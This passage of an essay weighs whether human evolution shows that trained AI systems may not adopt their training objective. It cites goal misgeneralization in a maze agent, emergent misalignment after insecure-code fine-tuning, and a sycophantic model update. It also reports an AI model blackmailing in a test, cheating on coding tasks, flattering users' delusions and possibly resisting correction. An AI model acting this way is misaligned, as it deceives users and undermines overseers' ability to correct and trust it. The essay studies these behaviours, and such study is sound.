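If selection has several objectives, premise 1 is false. People's mixed motives are then weaker evidence that minds fail to absorb an objective, because we might expect a process with mixed criteria to produce them. For example, a monk's wish for respect may come from both genetic and cultural selection. But the sperm-bank case still supports the weak claim, since donating would serve nearly all of a man's genes and he still doesn't do it.

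If the objective is ill-defined, nobody can say how far people have strayed from it, so neither Cannell's claim that evolution succeeded nor the opposing claim that it failed holds. Selection still favours whatever leaves more copies at each step, and the resulting minds still don't take this as their goal. But Yudkowsky can't call the objective "exact", and a process without an exact objective can't show what happens when a system trains on one.

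| Claim | Single objective | Several objectives | Ill-defined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained system need not adopt the outer criterion | Holds | Holds, with weaker evidence | Holds for the criterion at each step |
| An exact objective doesn't prevent this | Human case supports it | Human case says little | Human case says nothing |
| Behaviour will swerve catastrophically | Depends on premise 4 | Also needs a way to separate a swerve from a change of balance | No fixed point to swerve from |
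| Evolution succeeded with humans | Depends on copies or share | True for some objectives | No score to judge by |
| Evolution is the wrong comparison | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### If training also has several objectives

Critics often stress that engineers, unlike selection, can pick one goal and keep it fixed. That fairly describes a single training stage, but current language models go through several stages with different objectives, and their raters disagree. If selection also has several objectives, the two processes are more alike than the critics suggest. Premise 4 would then be easier to defend, but it would support a different conclusion.

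Suppose an assistant learns in training to give accuracy a weight of 1 and the user's approval a weight of 0.4. During training, a flattering falsehood never earns more than 1 unit of approval, worth 0.4, so the assistant prefers an accurate answer, worth 1. After release, it meets a user who would give 3 units of approval, worth 1.2, for agreeing with a delusion, so it agrees. Its goals and their weights are the same as in training, but the new option makes approval outweigh accuracy. Something similar may be true of a person who has fewer children because a rewarding career is now available.

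The assistant did adopt its training objective, and the fault is in the mixture, so this is not the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users may be a real example. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, attributes the flattery to training on human approval. Developers can respond by changing the weights in the mixture or adding examples, which selection can't do. But when the objectives conflict, nobody can say which behaviour would count as adopting them, so a developer may not know what to check for.

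### What trained models show directly

Some critics now argue that the analogy is obsolete because researchers can study trained networks directly. Defenders have also come to rely on it less. Harms argues that the book's case about goals doesn't depend on evolution, and cites an example from its online supplement. In that example, an AI system that learns to paint a barn red might care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of these would get the barn painted.

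In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues found this pattern in an agent trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when they moved it, the agent still went to the corner. The reward was precisely defined, so this experiment is evidence for the pattern even if selection's objective is ill-defined and the human case is not. In a similar game with a coin, simply placing the coin at random in some training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it.

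Barnett and colleagues would call the agent's behaviour predictable, because it kept doing what training had reinforced. That is reasonable, but to make the prediction an engineer has to notice which features of the training data always occur together, and this is much harder with a large language model than with a maze. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. This didn't happen when the training requests asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Few people would have predicted the result from either evolution or animal breeding.

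So the weak claim no longer depends on evolution. The strong claim is harder to test, because it concerns systems that could resist correction. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in six kinds of evidence from real models, including blackmail by Claude in a test, cheating on coding tasks and chatbots that feed users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are familiar human behaviour, and that such cases were rare in everyday use in late 2025.

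Neither reading settles much. Language models learn from human writing, so even a system with unusual goals might misbehave in human ways, and a harmful act is dangerous whether or not its motive seems familiar. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a friendly manner whatever the goals behind it. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings in cookies. They are right that suspicion needs evidence, but people know much more about coworkers' motives than about those of a new kind of system.

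Researchers can still test parts of the strong claim, such as whether safety training keeps working as models become more capable. Pope expects it to, because methods such as training on human feedback should carry over when developers change how they scale or build their networks. Soares also expects good results on such tests until a system becomes general enough to be dangerous, and says in advance that they won't reassure him. Human evolution can't settle this dispute either, because it is a single example with a disputed objective and a very different way of learning.
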